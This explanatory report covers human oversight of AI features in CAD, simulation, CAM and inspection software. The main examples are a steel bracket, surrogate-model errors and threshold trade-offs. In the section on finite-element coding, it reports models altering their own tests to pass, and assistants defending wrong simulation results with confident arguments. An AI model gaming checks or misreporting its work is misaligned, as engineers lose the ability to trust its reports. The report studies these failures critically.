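# Human Oversight of AI in Engineering and Manufacturing Software

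## What does AI do in design and production software, and where does a person decide?

Engineers and manufacturers use separate programs to draw a part, calculate its strength, prepare instructions for the cutting machine, run the factory and look after the finished product. Software companies have added artificial intelligence to all of these kinds of program. *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in U.S. Manufacturing*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines AI broadly as algorithms and machine learning that analyse data, optimise operations and support decisions. *AI in manufacturing*, a chapter from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, says manufacturers have used early forms of AI for more than forty years, though only for a few tasks.

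Much of this software is decision support, meaning that it flags, predicts or recommends something and leaves the decision to a person. This arrangement depends on human oversight, which is a person's ability and authority to understand, question, correct or stop what an AI tool does. A person can have the ability without the authority, as when an inspector sees that the software has rejected a sound part but is not allowed to release the part herself.

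A small steel bracket can illustrate where people make decisions. It is a plate 40 mm wide and 5 mm thick, welded at one end to a back plate that bolts onto a machine frame. A motor hangs from a hole near the other end. The bracket and its numbers are invented, but the products named in this section are real.

### From the drawing to the cutting machine

An engineer first sketches the bracket's geometry in computer-aided design (CAD) software. To define the shape, the sketch also needs dimensions, which fix sizes, and constraints, which fix relations, such as keeping two edges parallel or a hole on the centre line.

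Fusion, a widely sold CAD and manufacturing program, has a feature that proposes missing constraints and dimensions for a sketch, described in Autodesk's help page *AutoConstrain*. The engineer draws the sketch, adds a few important dimensions and runs the tool, which returns several alternatives. When she selects one, the proposed additions appear in purple on her drawing. She can edit or delete any of them or ask for more alternatives, and nothing enters the sketch until she accepts. Autodesk tells users to review the results thoroughly.

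Autodesk Research's *Using AI to Power AutoConstrain in Fusion Automated Sketching* describes a training method that helps show what she has to check. The researchers took a large set of constrained sketches, removed some constraints and dimensions at random, and trained the model to predict the missing ones. The model therefore learned how people usually complete sketches like this one, but it has no information about the motor. Suppose the motor hole is dimensioned from the free end of the plate in one result and from the welded end in another. Both results fully constrain the sketch and give the same bracket today. If a colleague lengthens the plate by 10 mm next year, the hole moves away from the frame in the first version and stays where it was in the second. Choosing the right version takes someone who knows what the motor drives.

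The first release of the feature did not change the lines a user had drawn. Fabbaloo's *AI Takes on Sketching and Drawings in Autodesk Fusion*, a trade-press report from a demonstration, quotes one presenter's explanation: "people get real nervous when tools change what they've drawn."

An AI assistant, which vendors often call a copilot, is a language-model feature in engineering software that answers questions, writes scripts or changes settings. By October 2025 every major CAD supplier had one in at least one product, according to ABI Research's analyst note *Recent Releases of CAD Software Emphasize AI Features*. According to Siemens' *Artificial intelligence (AI) in Designcenter CAD*, the Designcenter assistant can explain a task, recommend a design change or make the change. Autodesk (2026) announced in April that Fusion's assistant could write and run its own scripts in response to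 a plain-language request. Until then it could use only a fixed set of operations that Autodesk had built for it. In the same announcement, Autodesk says that users confirm administrative changes, such as those to projects and folders, before they take effect, but it mentions no such step for scripts. An engineer who asks the assistant to enlarge all of a bracket's holes by half a millimetre may therefore check the model only after it has changed.

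She might not have needed to draw the bracket. Companies keep their designs, versions and parts lists in product-data management software, and Fusion's Find Similar feature searches those designs by shape. Given a 3D model, it returns duplicates and near-duplicates, and the engineer decides whether to reuse one. Autodesk says users see only the designs they have permission to open, so an empty list can mean that the company has never made such a bracket or that it made one in a project she can't access.

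The next step is simulation, in which conventional software, called a solver, computes stresses in the bracket from physical equations. A surrogate model is trained on solver or test results to predict new results quickly. It predicts the stress from the bracket's shape and load, and the engineer decides whether the plate is thick enough. The prediction is trustworthy only within the model's range of validity, the inputs and conditions for which someone has shown it to work.

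Albright (2025), in *Is AI Ready for Engineering Prime Time?*, reported on a panel where two industry analysts discussed such tools. Both expected AI to let more people run simulations, and the panel held that a person with expertise in the field would still have to make the final evaluation. Those two expectations pull against each other somewhat, since the newcomers will have less of the expertise. One of the analysts, Sandeepak Natu of the consultancy CIMdata, advised users to judge results against basic physics. For the bracket that takes a minute. The textbook formula for bending stress in a plate fixed at one end is 6FL/(bt²), where F is the load, L its distance from the fixed end, b the width and t the thickness. With 500 newtons acting 60 mm out,

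6 × 500 × 60 / (40 × 5²) = 180 megapascals.

Ordinary structural steel starts to deform permanently at around 250 megapascals. The formula ignores the weld and the hole, so the true peak stress will be higher than its result, but a surrogate model that returned 18 megapascals would clearly be wrong.

A review of academic work and industry practice by Pacheco, Joosten and colleagues (2025) found that companies were already adding language models, adaptive interfaces and recommenders to simulation software. Albright quotes Prith Banerjee, a simulation executive at Synopsys, predicting that assistants in this software would soon go beyond answering questions and "actually do the settings".

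Once the design is final, computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) software turns it into toolpaths, the routes a cutting tool follows through the metal. Fusion's automated CAM programming, still a beta feature, suggests how to machine a part and can add the chosen strategies and tools to the user's document. CloudNC, which sells a similar product called CAM Assist, advises customers to treat it as their "junior CAM programmer", to review every toolpath, and to remember that they are responsible for the result. The comparison is good but limited, because a human junior can explain why she chose a cutter, and after a few months her supervisor knows which jobs she gets wrong.

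### On the factory floor and in service

Production-control software schedules the jobs and tracks each batch. It is closely connected to operational technology, the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The OECD's list of AI uses includes systems that tune a process in near real time, for example by adjusting welding temperature to get stronger joints. Such a system takes in sensor readings from the bracket's weld and returns a new setting. The factory can show the setting to an operator, who applies it, or send it straight to the welding machine and let the operator intervene if something looks wrong.

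At inspection, a camera photographs each weld, and a model trained on labelled pictures of good and bad parts returns a defect score that rises with the likelihood of a fault. Brackets that score above the factory's cut-off go to a person, who scraps or releases them, and those below it go on to packing. The cut-off is also a human decision, usually made earlier by someone else. If the factory lowers it, the software flags more of the real faults but also more of the sound parts.

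Months later, the bracket is holding its motor in a customer's plant. Predictive-maintenance software compares readings such as vibration or temperature with the machine's normal pattern and returns an alert or an estimate of the time left before failure. A maintenance planner then decides whether to stop the line. The OECD considers this one of the more mature uses of AI in manufacturing, but notes that the models still have few examples to learn from because serious failures are rare.

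### Sorting the tools by what they leave to the person

Product names do not reliably show whether the software or a person decides. Maher, in *AI expands role in CAD engineering*, found that what one vendor calls an agent another calls a copilot, and that some of the longest-standing features are neither. Siemens, for example, has had a function that predicts the user's next command since 2019, and since 2023 it has had one that predicts how a part will perform. It is more useful to ask what the person still has to do and what happens if they do nothing.

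| What the software does | On the bracket | What the person still does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags an issue | Defect score above the cut-off; maintenance alert | Investigates, then scraps, repairs or dismisses | The flagged part waits; unflagged parts go on |
| Predicts a value | Stress from a surrogate model | Judges the number and draws the conclusion | The number goes unused |
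| Recommends an action | Suggested constraints; a proposed weld setting | Accepts, edits or rejects | Nothing changes |
| Produces an artefact | A set of toolpaths; a script | Checks the whole product before using it | The draft goes unused |
| Acts unless stopped | Weld settings that go straight to the machine | Watches, and intervenes in time | The action goes ahead |

The categories overlap. Fusion's assistant can report the bracket's volume, change a hole and run a script within one conversation, so it belongs in several rows. A toolpath starts as a recommendation for the programmer to study and becomes an artefact once it is in her document. The term "decision-support tool" barely fits the last row, because the person no longer makes the decision and can only veto it. Sometimes everyone wants that arrangement, as with the OECD's example of systems that detect a person near heavy machinery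 and disable the machine, where waiting for approval would defeat the purpose.

On the cards it publishes about its AI features, Autodesk divides them more coarsely, into those whose output users can review, edit or approve before a final action and those whose output the software applies automatically. The cards show whether a review is possible, but users decide whether to carry it out.

### A missing flag is also information

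Software that only flags parts still affects which ones a person reviews, though flagging looks like the mildest entry in the table. In the first row, a person decides what to do with a flagged bracket, but a bracket without a flag goes to packing without anyone making a fresh decision about it.

A miss is a real fault that the tool does not flag, and a false alarm is a flag where there is no fault. Suppose that 10 brackets in a batch of 1,000 have a cracked weld. The software flags 8 of the 10, and it also flags 40 of the 990 sound ones. The inspector receives 48 brackets, and five out of six are fine. The other 952 go on, including the two cracked ones it missed.

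Before inspection, any given bracket had a 1% chance of a crack. For a bracket without a flag the chance is 2 in 952, or about 0.2%. So the silence carries real information, and people are right to act on it: a packer who re-examined all 952 would be throwing away most of what the factory paid for. In general, if p is the share of faulty parts, m the share of faults that the tool misses and f the share of sound parts that it flags, then

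P(fault | no flag) = mp / (mp + (1 − f)(1 − p)).

How far the packer can trust an unflagged bracket depends on the miss rate, m, which nobody on the line can see. If the lighting changes and the software starts to miss five cracks out of ten, the chance of a crack in an unflagged bracket rises to about 0.5%. If the camera fails and the software passes everything, the chance goes back to 1%. In either case the packer sees an unflagged bracket, just as when the software is working normally. A person checks each false alarm and discovers the mistake, but a miss is discovered only if someone inspects the part for another reason or the part breaks.

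The same holds for a maintenance planner who leaves a machine running because no alert has arrived, and for an engineer who takes an empty search result to mean that she needs a new design. It also holds for software without AI. Fusion's April 2026 release added a check on threaded fasteners that identifies problems such as a bolt with too little thread engagement. Autodesk lists the check as an ordinary design tool, but an engineer who sees no warning will still treat the bracket's bolts as settled.

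In all these cases, the person's goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's output when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. People can rely on the tool too much or too little. An engineer who rejects every suggested constraint avoids the tool's mistakes but gets no benefit from it. Misses are the hardest errors to correct because the software doesn't show the engineer what it failed to find.

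### How widely companies use these tools

Fairly few manufacturers use AI, according to official statistics. In the European Union, 10.6% of manufacturers with ten or more employees used it in 2024, up from about 7% in 2021, according to the OECD. Much of that use was for office work. Text mining was the most common technology, at 4.6%, while 2.7% used image recognition, which can inspect welds, and 2.8% used AI to optimise production processes. By 2025 the total had risen to 17% of EU manufacturers, with 6% using three or more AI technologies, according to the bank ING, which used Eurostat data. The 17% is still below the 20% for all EU businesses reported in Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

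US figures are similar. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use among all businesses at 17% to 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. National data in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* place manufacturing in the lower half of sectors for AI use. In *AI Adoption in U.S. Manufacturing Has Quadrupled* (2026), the vendor Digit Software concluded from the Census figures that 87% of US manufacturing facilities did not yet use AI.

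Surveys by companies that sell the software report much higher AI use than other sources do. Autodesk reports that 98% of leaders in design, construction, manufacturing and media use at least one AI tool. Parsec, which sells production software, found that 72% of manufacturers had adopted AI. SimScale, a simulation vendor, reports in *The State of Engineering AI 2026* (2026) that 92% of organisations deploy surrogate models.

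These surveys reach a narrower group than a national sample does, one that is probably more enthusiastic about AI, and "adopted" can cover a single trial. Far fewer respondents reported extensive use when the vendors asked follow-up questions. Digital Engineering 24/7 reported that only 8% of SimScale's respondents called their surrogate models extensively deployed, and only 10% of Parsec's manufacturers had adopted AI and automation at scale. McKinsey's *On the brink of a revolution?* reported a similar gap in 2023, when two-thirds of respondents had used AI in simulation but 5% used it at scale. A fair reading for 2026 is that most engineers with current CAD software have access to such features, a minority of manufacturers use AI at all, and even fewer depend on it in production.

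Even the official figures are of limited use for studying oversight, because they count firms that use AI and give little detail about individual uses within production. The OECD would like better surveys to fill this gap. The figures may also be too low, because an engineer who accepts a suggested constraint may not think of it as using AI, and whoever fills in her firm's questionnaire may never hear of it.

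## How do AI tools for design and simulation go wrong?

An AI assistant and a surrogate model can each give an engineer the wrong stress for her bracket, but for different reasons. An assistant turns her words into a problem for the solver, and if it sets up the wrong problem, the solver will still compute a precise answer. A surrogate model replaces the solver, so its errors come from estimating a result that no solver has computed.

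### From a request to a result

Suppose the engineer types "check whether this bracket can hold the motor". Most such checks use finite element analysis, in which a solver divides the part into thousands of small pieces, called elements, and calculates the forces between them. The solver first needs the material, the motor's weight and where it acts, which faces stay fixed, and the element size. The request settles none of these. The assistant takes what it can from her words and the open file, supplies the rest itself, writes a script or an input file, and starts the solver. It then reads the output and reports a stress.

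Older simulation software made users choose each setting from a menu. Wong (2026), who interviewed simulation specialists for the trade press article *Catching Your AI's Hallucination*, noted that the menus intimidated newcomers but left a record of their choices to check when a result looked wrong. A user who types a request instead can leave out a setting without noticing. Careful wording helps only partly, because a text prompt cannot specify every detail of a shape (*Text-to-CAD Evaluation with CADTests*, 2026).

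Some developers try to show which values the tool supplied. *CFD Forge* (2026) presents a research tool for fluid-flow simulation that takes missing settings from a standard recipe and labels every value as either stated by the user or inferred, so an engineer can go straight to the inferred ones. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a Stanford tool for simulating underground carbon dioxide storage that logs every default its fixed rules supply. Nothing in the file marks which values the language model wrote, so the log leaves them out, although they are probably the ones an engineer would most want to check.

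A tool may warn users about a problem and still run the simulation. *A Constrained Natural-Language Interface for Variational Multi-Physics Finite Element Simulations in FEniCS* (2026) describes a tool that warns users when they specify nearly incompressible materials, such as rubber, but then runs the solver with a type of element poorly suited to them.

The script can be wrong even when the request is complete. Suppose the engineer states that the motor pulls down with 500 newtons at the hole, 60 mm from the weld, but the script spreads that force evenly between the weld and the hole. The force now acts 30 mm out on average, so the calculated bending stress halves, from 180 megapascals to 90. Both figures are below the steel's limit of about 250. But if the motor briefly pulls twice as hard whenever it starts, the true stress is 360 and the bracket bends permanently, while the script returns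 180 in a run that looks normal.

Loads seem to be a weak point. *VFEAgent* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on writing finite-element scripts, and scored loads separately from boundary conditions (which parts of the simulated object are held still or forced to move). GPT-5 scored 0.81 out of 1 for boundary conditions and 0.39 for loads. The three other language models, also from 2025, did worse on loads too. The most common type of failure, at 45%, was easier to spot. The scripts often defined a whole finite-element model but left out the command to run it.

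*An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) sorts errors by whether anyone would notice them. In a simulation of moving atoms, for example, if the user asks for a time step of 2 femtoseconds and the assistant sets 1, the error is benign. A step of 3 can be a silent error, because the simulation finishes and produces plausible data, but the thermodynamics are corrupted. A loud error crashes the run. Silent errors are the most worrying, according to the paper, because only someone who reads the script can find them.

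An AI tool can break a simulation while trying to repair it. During development of the Stanford tool, Taverniers and colleagues had the model regenerate an entire input file to remove warnings. The new file produced no warnings, but it no longer contained the event that drove the solver, so the simulator exited without taking a single time step. The final version of the tool therefore limits the model to small local edits of an existing file and checks that the parts that worked before are still there.

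### Files that run but miss the intent

The easiest check on an AI-generated design file is whether it runs, but that is a poor guide to whether the file is right. *RealCADBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well nine language models could write programs to build industrial parts in FreeCAD, an open-source CAD package. The models worked from descriptions, drawings, photographs or rendered images, and the published results cover 1,745 parts. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of programs that ran, at 93%. The parts its programs produced had an average overlap with the reference of 0.38 by volume and 0.14 by surface, where 1 is a perfect match. No model averaged more than 0.17 by surface.

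These scores are partly harsh and partly lenient. A photograph doesn't show the back of a part, so no model could have matched every reference exactly, and GPT-5.5 is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. But the scoring rescales each part to the size of the reference, so a bracket twice the right size would lose no points. Missing small features also barely lower the volume overlap. If the bracket's plate is 80 mm long and the motor hole is 10 mm across, a version without the hole still has a volume overlap of about 0.975 with the correct one, but nobody can bolt a motor to it. Li and colleagues list missing fine structures among the recurring failures.

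*Text2CAD-Bench* (2026) found that code that runs, precise geometry and an understanding of the design's purpose were largely independent of one another. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (2026) reports that some tools' scores on FoamBench, a set of fluid-flow tasks, differed by about 20 points depending on whether a language model judged that the simulation had run properly or a strict test compared the numbers.

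*CADEngBench* (2026) also checks how a CAD model behaves when someone changes a parameter. This would catch errors that comparing finished shapes cannot, such as a hole that moves the wrong way when a colleague lengthens the plate.

Taverniers and colleagues found that a language model can write a valid simulation file that doesn't produce an acceptable simulation. Giving the model current documentation and working examples raised the number of structurally valid files from 5 out of 20 to 20 out of 20, but all 20 simulations passed the full set of checks only when fixed rules prepared the whole input. In supporting tests, some simulations passed the physics checks but didn't match the problem description. A simulation with the wrong injection rate, for instance, can still conserve mass.

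### Different answers to the same request

A language model picks its words partly at random, so an engineer who sends the same request twice can get two different scripts. To measure how much this matters, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) tested 15 models on 17 finite element programming tasks, such as bending a thin plate or tracking how a solid vibrates, with five attempts per task. An attempt succeeded only if the code matched a reference program on every test input. When models could give only one answer per attempt and could not run their code, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, succeeding in 87.1% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4%.

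The researchers then estimated, for each model, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds and the chance that all three do. If a model gets a task right in three tries out of five, the first chance is 100%, because with only two failures, any group of three tries must include a success. The second is 10%, because only one of the ten possible groups of three consists entirely of successes.

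Claude Opus 5, in a set-up that let it run and revise its code, scored 96.5% on the first measure and 77.1% on the second. The higher figure is useful to someone who can tell which of three answers is right, but the lower one is more relevant to an engineer who uses the assistant on three jobs and trusts it each time. The tasks spelled out the equations, material and boundary conditions in detail, so none of these failures came from a vague request like the one about the bracket.

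Many of the wrong programs had passed tests that the model wrote for itself. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 runs in which a model could test its code and still submitted a wrong version. In 73%, the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested its vibration solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver failed on a distorted mesh. In 28.5%, the program and its test contained the same error, as when Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and calculated the expected answer from the same misreading. In 12%, the model changed the test, or its reading of the test, rather than the program. Language models assigned these categories, and the three initial judges agreed completely in only 104 cases, so the percentages are rough. They are still a good reason to give little weight to an assistant's report that its checks passed.

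Having a second model test the code can help. When GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source, the chance that all three attempts succeed rose to 88.8%, compared with 68.8% and 79.4% for the two models working alone in a single pass. The gain depends on the two models making different mistakes, but *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites research on more than 350 language models that found that their errors were substantially correlated.

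### Wrong results with good arguments behind them

In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) followed one researcher through a complete project. The researcher had a degree in electrical engineering but no background in simulation. In April and May 2026, he or she used GPT and Claude coding assistants to model how graphene, a one-atom layer of carbon, grows on copper foil in a hot tube of gas. When the researcher asked for the whole model in one prompt, the solver never converged on an answer. Building the model in six stages worked, but two kinds of error kept appearing.

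Chiang and He call the first kind of failure a false summit, where the simulation converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. Gas in the furnace drops to about a quarter of its original density as it heats up, and the AI assistants wrote a transport equation that ignored this. In the worst case, the simulated methane level fell to about 27% of its inlet value, which on a plot looked as if the copper surface were consuming the gas. Switching off the surface reaction shows whether the equation or the reaction is causing the drop, because without the reaction the methane should stay nearly uniform.

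In another false summit, the model showed copper filling up with graphene about 200 times too fast. Across three revisions of the model, the assistant justified the wrong results with a textbook argument about reaction speed and gas flow instead of finding the faulty equations. If a user had asked whether the result made sense, the assistant would have said yes and argued for it well.

The second kind, silent drift, is an unchecked number carried from one stage to the next. GPT set the gas speed at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second when the correct value was 3.45, and the researcher wrote 13 more prompts before anyone noticed the error. Giving the assistants explicit rules from the scientific literature cut the number of prompts in the last stage by 91% for GPT and 64% for Claude, but both kinds of error still occurred. This is a single case study, and both suppliers have since released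 stronger models.

There is much less evidence on commercial assistants. Some can do less harm because they do less. *Work Faster and Smarter With Ansys Engineering Copilot, Your AI-Enabled Assistant* (Wang, 2025) describes a feature that uses GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to answer questions about the software and find training material. It could give bad advice, but the user still entered the settings. *AI for Better UX in Computer-Aided Engineering* (Ulan uulu, Kulyabin and colleagues) reviewed vendors' publications and found that they generally lacked formal test results for the benefits they claimed, so an engineer can't look up how often the assistant in her software gets a load wrong.

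### What a surrogate model learns, and where it stops

To build a surrogate model for the bracket, an engineer first chooses ranges, say plates 4 to 8 mm thick and 40 to 80 mm long. She runs the solver on a few hundred sampled combinations and trains a model to reproduce the stresses, keeping some of the results back to test it. The surrogate then returns a stress almost at once for any numbers she enters, even for a plate 300 mm long, which is far outside the range it was trained on.

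Each step affects the surrogate's predictions. If the solver runs treat the weld as perfectly rigid, the surrogate reproduces that simplification, and comparing it with the same solver won't reveal the problem. If few of the samples are both long and thin, the surrogate will predict long, thin parts poorly, even when both dimensions are within their ranges. The test score is an average, and *GeoQ* (2026) distinguishes such averages from the error on the design an engineer is asking about. For example, a surrogate that is 1% wrong on 95 brackets and 21% wrong on the other five has an average error of 2%.

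Even within the range of its training data, a surrogate can predict some outputs less accurately than others. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, trained surrogates on the airflow around 3,252 car shapes. On new cars of the same body style, the predicted drag was off by 4% to 6% on average, but the error in surface pressure was more than 20%. Drag is a sum over the whole surface, so local errors can cancel out. A surrogate accurate enough to compare the drag of two cars may therefore be too inaccurate to find the force on a door mirror.

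Outside the range, the error has no natural limit. For example, the deflection of a beam fixed at one end under a given load grows with the cube of its length. If the deflection is 1 at length 1, it is L³ at length L. A very simple surrogate would be the tangent to this curve at length 1, which is the line 3L − 2.

| Length | True deflection | Straight-line surrogate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | −0.5 | Bends the wrong way |
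| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.0 | None |
| 1.1 | 1.331 | 1.3 | 2% low |
| 1.2 | 1.728 | 1.6 | 7% low |
| 1.5 | 3.375 | 2.5 | 26% low |
| 2.0 | 8.000 | 4.0 | 50% low |

If x is the distance from length 1, the true deflection is 1 + 3x + 3x² + x³. The line keeps only the first two terms. The other two add up to 0.128 at x = 0.2 and to 4, half the true deflection, at x = 1. A line fitted to solver runs between lengths 0.9 and 1.1 would be almost the same, and it would pass a test on other beams from that range with errors below 3%. At length 2 it returns a number in the same format with no warning, because the formula doesn't include the range of the data it was fitted to.

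An optimiser, a program that searches for the best design, makes this worse because it tends to select designs that the surrogate rates too highly. Suppose an engineer wants the longest beam whose deflection does not exceed 4. The line gives a length of 2, but the real deflection at that length is 8. The correct length is about 1.59. *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026) describes this weakness in aerodynamic design. Its surrogate was not consistently reliable on shapes that the search had pushed far from the training data, although this did not make the final designs much worse in the cases studied.

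Real surrogates are curved, unlike the straight line in the beam example, and their errors outside the training range are harder to predict. *Neural Operators for Design-Space Surrogate Modeling of Tendon-Actuated Continuum Robots* (2026) tested several surrogates of flexible robot arms on designs outside that range. Most models' errors grew steeply with distance from the training data, but one model's error levelled off, which made it the most accurate far from the data. This surprised the researchers, and an engineer couldn't have picked that model from its results inside the range.

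*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) reports how well a surrogate predicted car drag for a body style missing from its training data. The average error was 14.88%. Drag varied so little among the 15 test cars that the surrogate's squared error was about 19 times that of predicting the group's average for every car, so engineers could not have used it to tell a better design from a worse one. After the researchers added solver results for the new style and retrained the surrogate, the average error fell to 1.84%. A surrogate's range of validity can therefore be extended, but this requires more solver runs.

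### Warnings about unfamiliar designs

The simplest warning system checks whether each input is within the training range. That works for the beam, since a length of 2 is well outside 0.9 to 1.1, but it misses changes in anything that isn't an input. If a surrogate was trained on steel brackets and takes only dimensions as inputs, an aluminium bracket with dimensions in the training range will pass the check, even though aluminium bends about three times as far under the same load.

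When there are many inputs, the software has to combine them into one distance from the training data, and some inputs matter more than others. By the bending formula, making the plate 20% thinner raises the stress by 56%, while making it 20% narrower raises it by 25%. A distance that treats the two changes alike will understate the risk of one or exaggerate the risk of the other. *GeoQ* cautions that methods of this kind are reliable only if the distance follows the directions in which the error changes.

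Other methods estimate uncertainty from the surrogate itself. A deep ensemble trains several models and treats disagreement between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. This would fail on the beam, because models of the same kind trained on similar data can make similar errors. A line through the true deflections at lengths 0.9 and 1.1 predicts 4.04 at length 2, and a line through those at 0.95 and 1.05 predicts 4.01. The two predictions agree to within 1%, but both are about half the true value.

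Tangsali and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA tested three methods on their car surrogates. The first was an ensemble of five models. The second, dropout, runs a single model 20 times with random parts switched off and measures the spread of the results. The third, based on a Gaussian process, compares the model's internal description of a new car with those of the training cars and adds a learned estimate of the usual leftover error. All the training cars were fastbacks, which have a sloping rear, but the test included notchbacks, which have a separate boot, and estate cars.

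| | Gaussian process | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastbacks: true values inside the "95%" interval | 90% | 51% | 68% |
| The same after rescaling | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Notchback scored as more uncertain than a fastback | 51% | 45% | 56% |
| Estate scored as more uncertain than a fastback | 72% | 65% | 88% |
| Estates: rise in pressure error | 24% | 18% | 35% |
| Estates: rise in stated pressure uncertainty | 4% | 3% | 11% |

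The third and fourth rows give the probability that a randomly chosen car of the new style gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen fastback, so 50% is no better than guessing. None of the methods could reliably tell notchbacks from the cars in the training data. That did little harm here, because the pressure errors on notchbacks were only about 4% to 5% higher. The results for estates matter more, because the methods often flagged these cars as unfamiliar but the stated uncertainty rose far less than the error did. Rescaling cannot fix this, because it multiplies the uncertainty for familiar and unfamiliar cars by the same factor.

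A second experiment used wing sections at different angles to the airflow. The researchers trained the models on angles from about −2.5° to 12.5° and tested them up to 2.5° beyond either end. The Gaussian process and dropout usually gave the unfamiliar angles higher uncertainty. But after the researchers rescaled the uncertainties using angles inside the training range, the typical error outside that range was 4.7 times the stated uncertainty for the Gaussian process and twice the stated uncertainty for dropout. These methods can therefore correctly flag a case as unfamiliar but badly understate how wrong the prediction is.

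Another weakness is that the Gaussian process measures distance between the model's internal representations of shapes, not between the shapes themselves. If an unfamiliar car has nearly the same representation as a familiar one, the method does not detect the difference.

The uncertainty estimates were better at showing where on a car the prediction was weak. With all three methods, places with higher uncertainty tended to have larger errors, and both were notably high at the roof's trailing edge. Using the scores to choose which whole cars to send back to the solver produced a modest improvement. An engineer can reasonably use a map of the uncertainty to decide where to look first, but low uncertainty is poor evidence that an unusual design is safe.

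### Practitioners' signs of a false result

The specialists Wong interviewed in June 2026 look for several signs of error, most of which take some knowledge of the field to recognize. Santosh Kini, who manages simulation products at Keysight, first checks whether the result breaks basic physics, for example with an impossible temperature or more fluid leaving a closed system than entering it. He compares predictions with the standard problems that engineers use to validate solvers. He is also suspicious when two very similar sets of inputs give widely different results. And he asks what the training data covered, since a model trained only on smooth flow should not be used to predict turbulent flow.

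Krystian Link of Rand, which resells Ansys software, said he had to question an AI tool several times about results that seemed odd. He advises showing it more examples of the same type of simulation rather than asking more questions about the same model. His advice fits Chiang and He's finding that further prompting produced better arguments for the wrong answer. All the specialists in the article work for companies that sell simulation products, and they were describing their experience, so nobody knows what share of false results these signs would catch.

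The beam example gives some idea of which errors go unnoticed. At length 0.5, the surrogate predicts that the beam bends upwards under a downward load, which anyone would notice is wrong. The error at length 2 is harder to spot because the prediction is positive and of a believable size. Similar inputs also give similar results, as increasing the length to 2.01 only changes the prediction from 4 to 4.03. General checks like these also misled the language models in the finite element study. In 70% of the failed runs, the models had treated them as proof that the numbers were right.

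Comparing the surrogate's prediction with a known answer exposes the error if the comparison covers the length in question. For an unusual shape, the known answer has to come from a solver run, which Kini recommends to confirm predictions. For the beam, the engineer needs only the cube rule. Doubling the length should multiply the deflection by eight, but if she enters lengths 1 and 2, she will see the surrogate multiply it by four.

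## How do AI tools for inspection, maintenance and process control go wrong?

Engineers can check a design tool's output for mistakes before anyone makes the part, but there is less time on the factory floor. Inspection software checks thousands of parts in a shift, and nobody rechecks most of them. Manufacturers therefore need to know how often the software passes defective parts, how often it rejects good ones, and whether either rate has changed since installation.

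### From an image to a reject

Most production lines make far more good parts than bad ones, so developers often train inspection models on good parts alone. Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line*, describe such a system for a machine that inspects strips of five liquid-filled plastic vials. The model learned to compress a picture of part of a good vial into 64 numbers and rebuild the picture from them. Its training pictures contained no black spots, so when a vial has one, the rebuilt picture should lack it. The software scores how much the two pictures differ, with 0 meaning they are identical, and the machine rejects the strip if the score is above a threshold.

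The method misses a defect when the model copies it too well. According to Ferrari and colleagues, earlier models of this type often did so. In one of their own examples, the model redrew a burn mark as a bubble, which is normal in these vials.

The software divides each strip into 60 pictures, and one high score is enough to reject the whole strip. That makes misses rarer, but the false alarms add up. If each picture of a good strip had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of rejecting the strip would be

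1 − 0.999^60 = 5.8%.

The developers had to retune their thresholds to allow for this. In the final test, the machine inspected 141 defective and 120 good strips ten times each, and a strip counted as correct if the machine judged it correctly at least seven times. The machine got 96.4% right by that standard, which is a little generous because a defective strip that passes inspection three times in ten still counts as a success.

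### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a factory inspects 10,000 brackets, 100 of them defective, with a tool that catches 93% of defects and passes 98% of good parts. The tool flags 93 defective brackets and 198 good ones (2% of 9,900). An inspector therefore receives 291 brackets, of which 32% are defective. The tool passes the other 9,709, and 7 of those are defective, or about 1 in 1,390.

Two flags in three are false, even though both percentages sound high, because good brackets outnumber defective ones by 99 to 1. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) lists a production dataset from Bosch in which only 0.6% of the examples are anomalies. At that rate, 22% of the same tool's flags would be right. If the factory improved its welding until only 10 brackets in 10,000 were defective, the share would fall to about 4%, although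 the tool had not changed.

The table below quantifies the trade-off between misses and false alarms. The middle row is the example above. The other two rows assume that the scores of good and defective brackets follow two bell curves of the same width.

| Threshold | Good parts flagged | Defects missed | Flags that are right | Defects among passed parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 495 | 3 | 16% | 1 in 3,136 |
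| As above | 198 | 7 | 32% | 1 in 1,387 |
| Higher | 50 | 17 | 62% | 1 in 580 |

Going from the bottom row to the middle one adds about 15 false alarms for each extra defect caught. Going from the middle row to the top one catches four more defects but adds 297 false alarms, or about 74 per defect. That is worth doing if a missed crack costs the factory more than 74 needless inspections. The right threshold therefore depends on what a miss costs, which the software supplier usually doesn't know. It also depends on what comes next on the line. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* describes a line where a second inspection can catch the misses but a false alarm sends a good part straight to waste, so avoiding false alarms may matter more.

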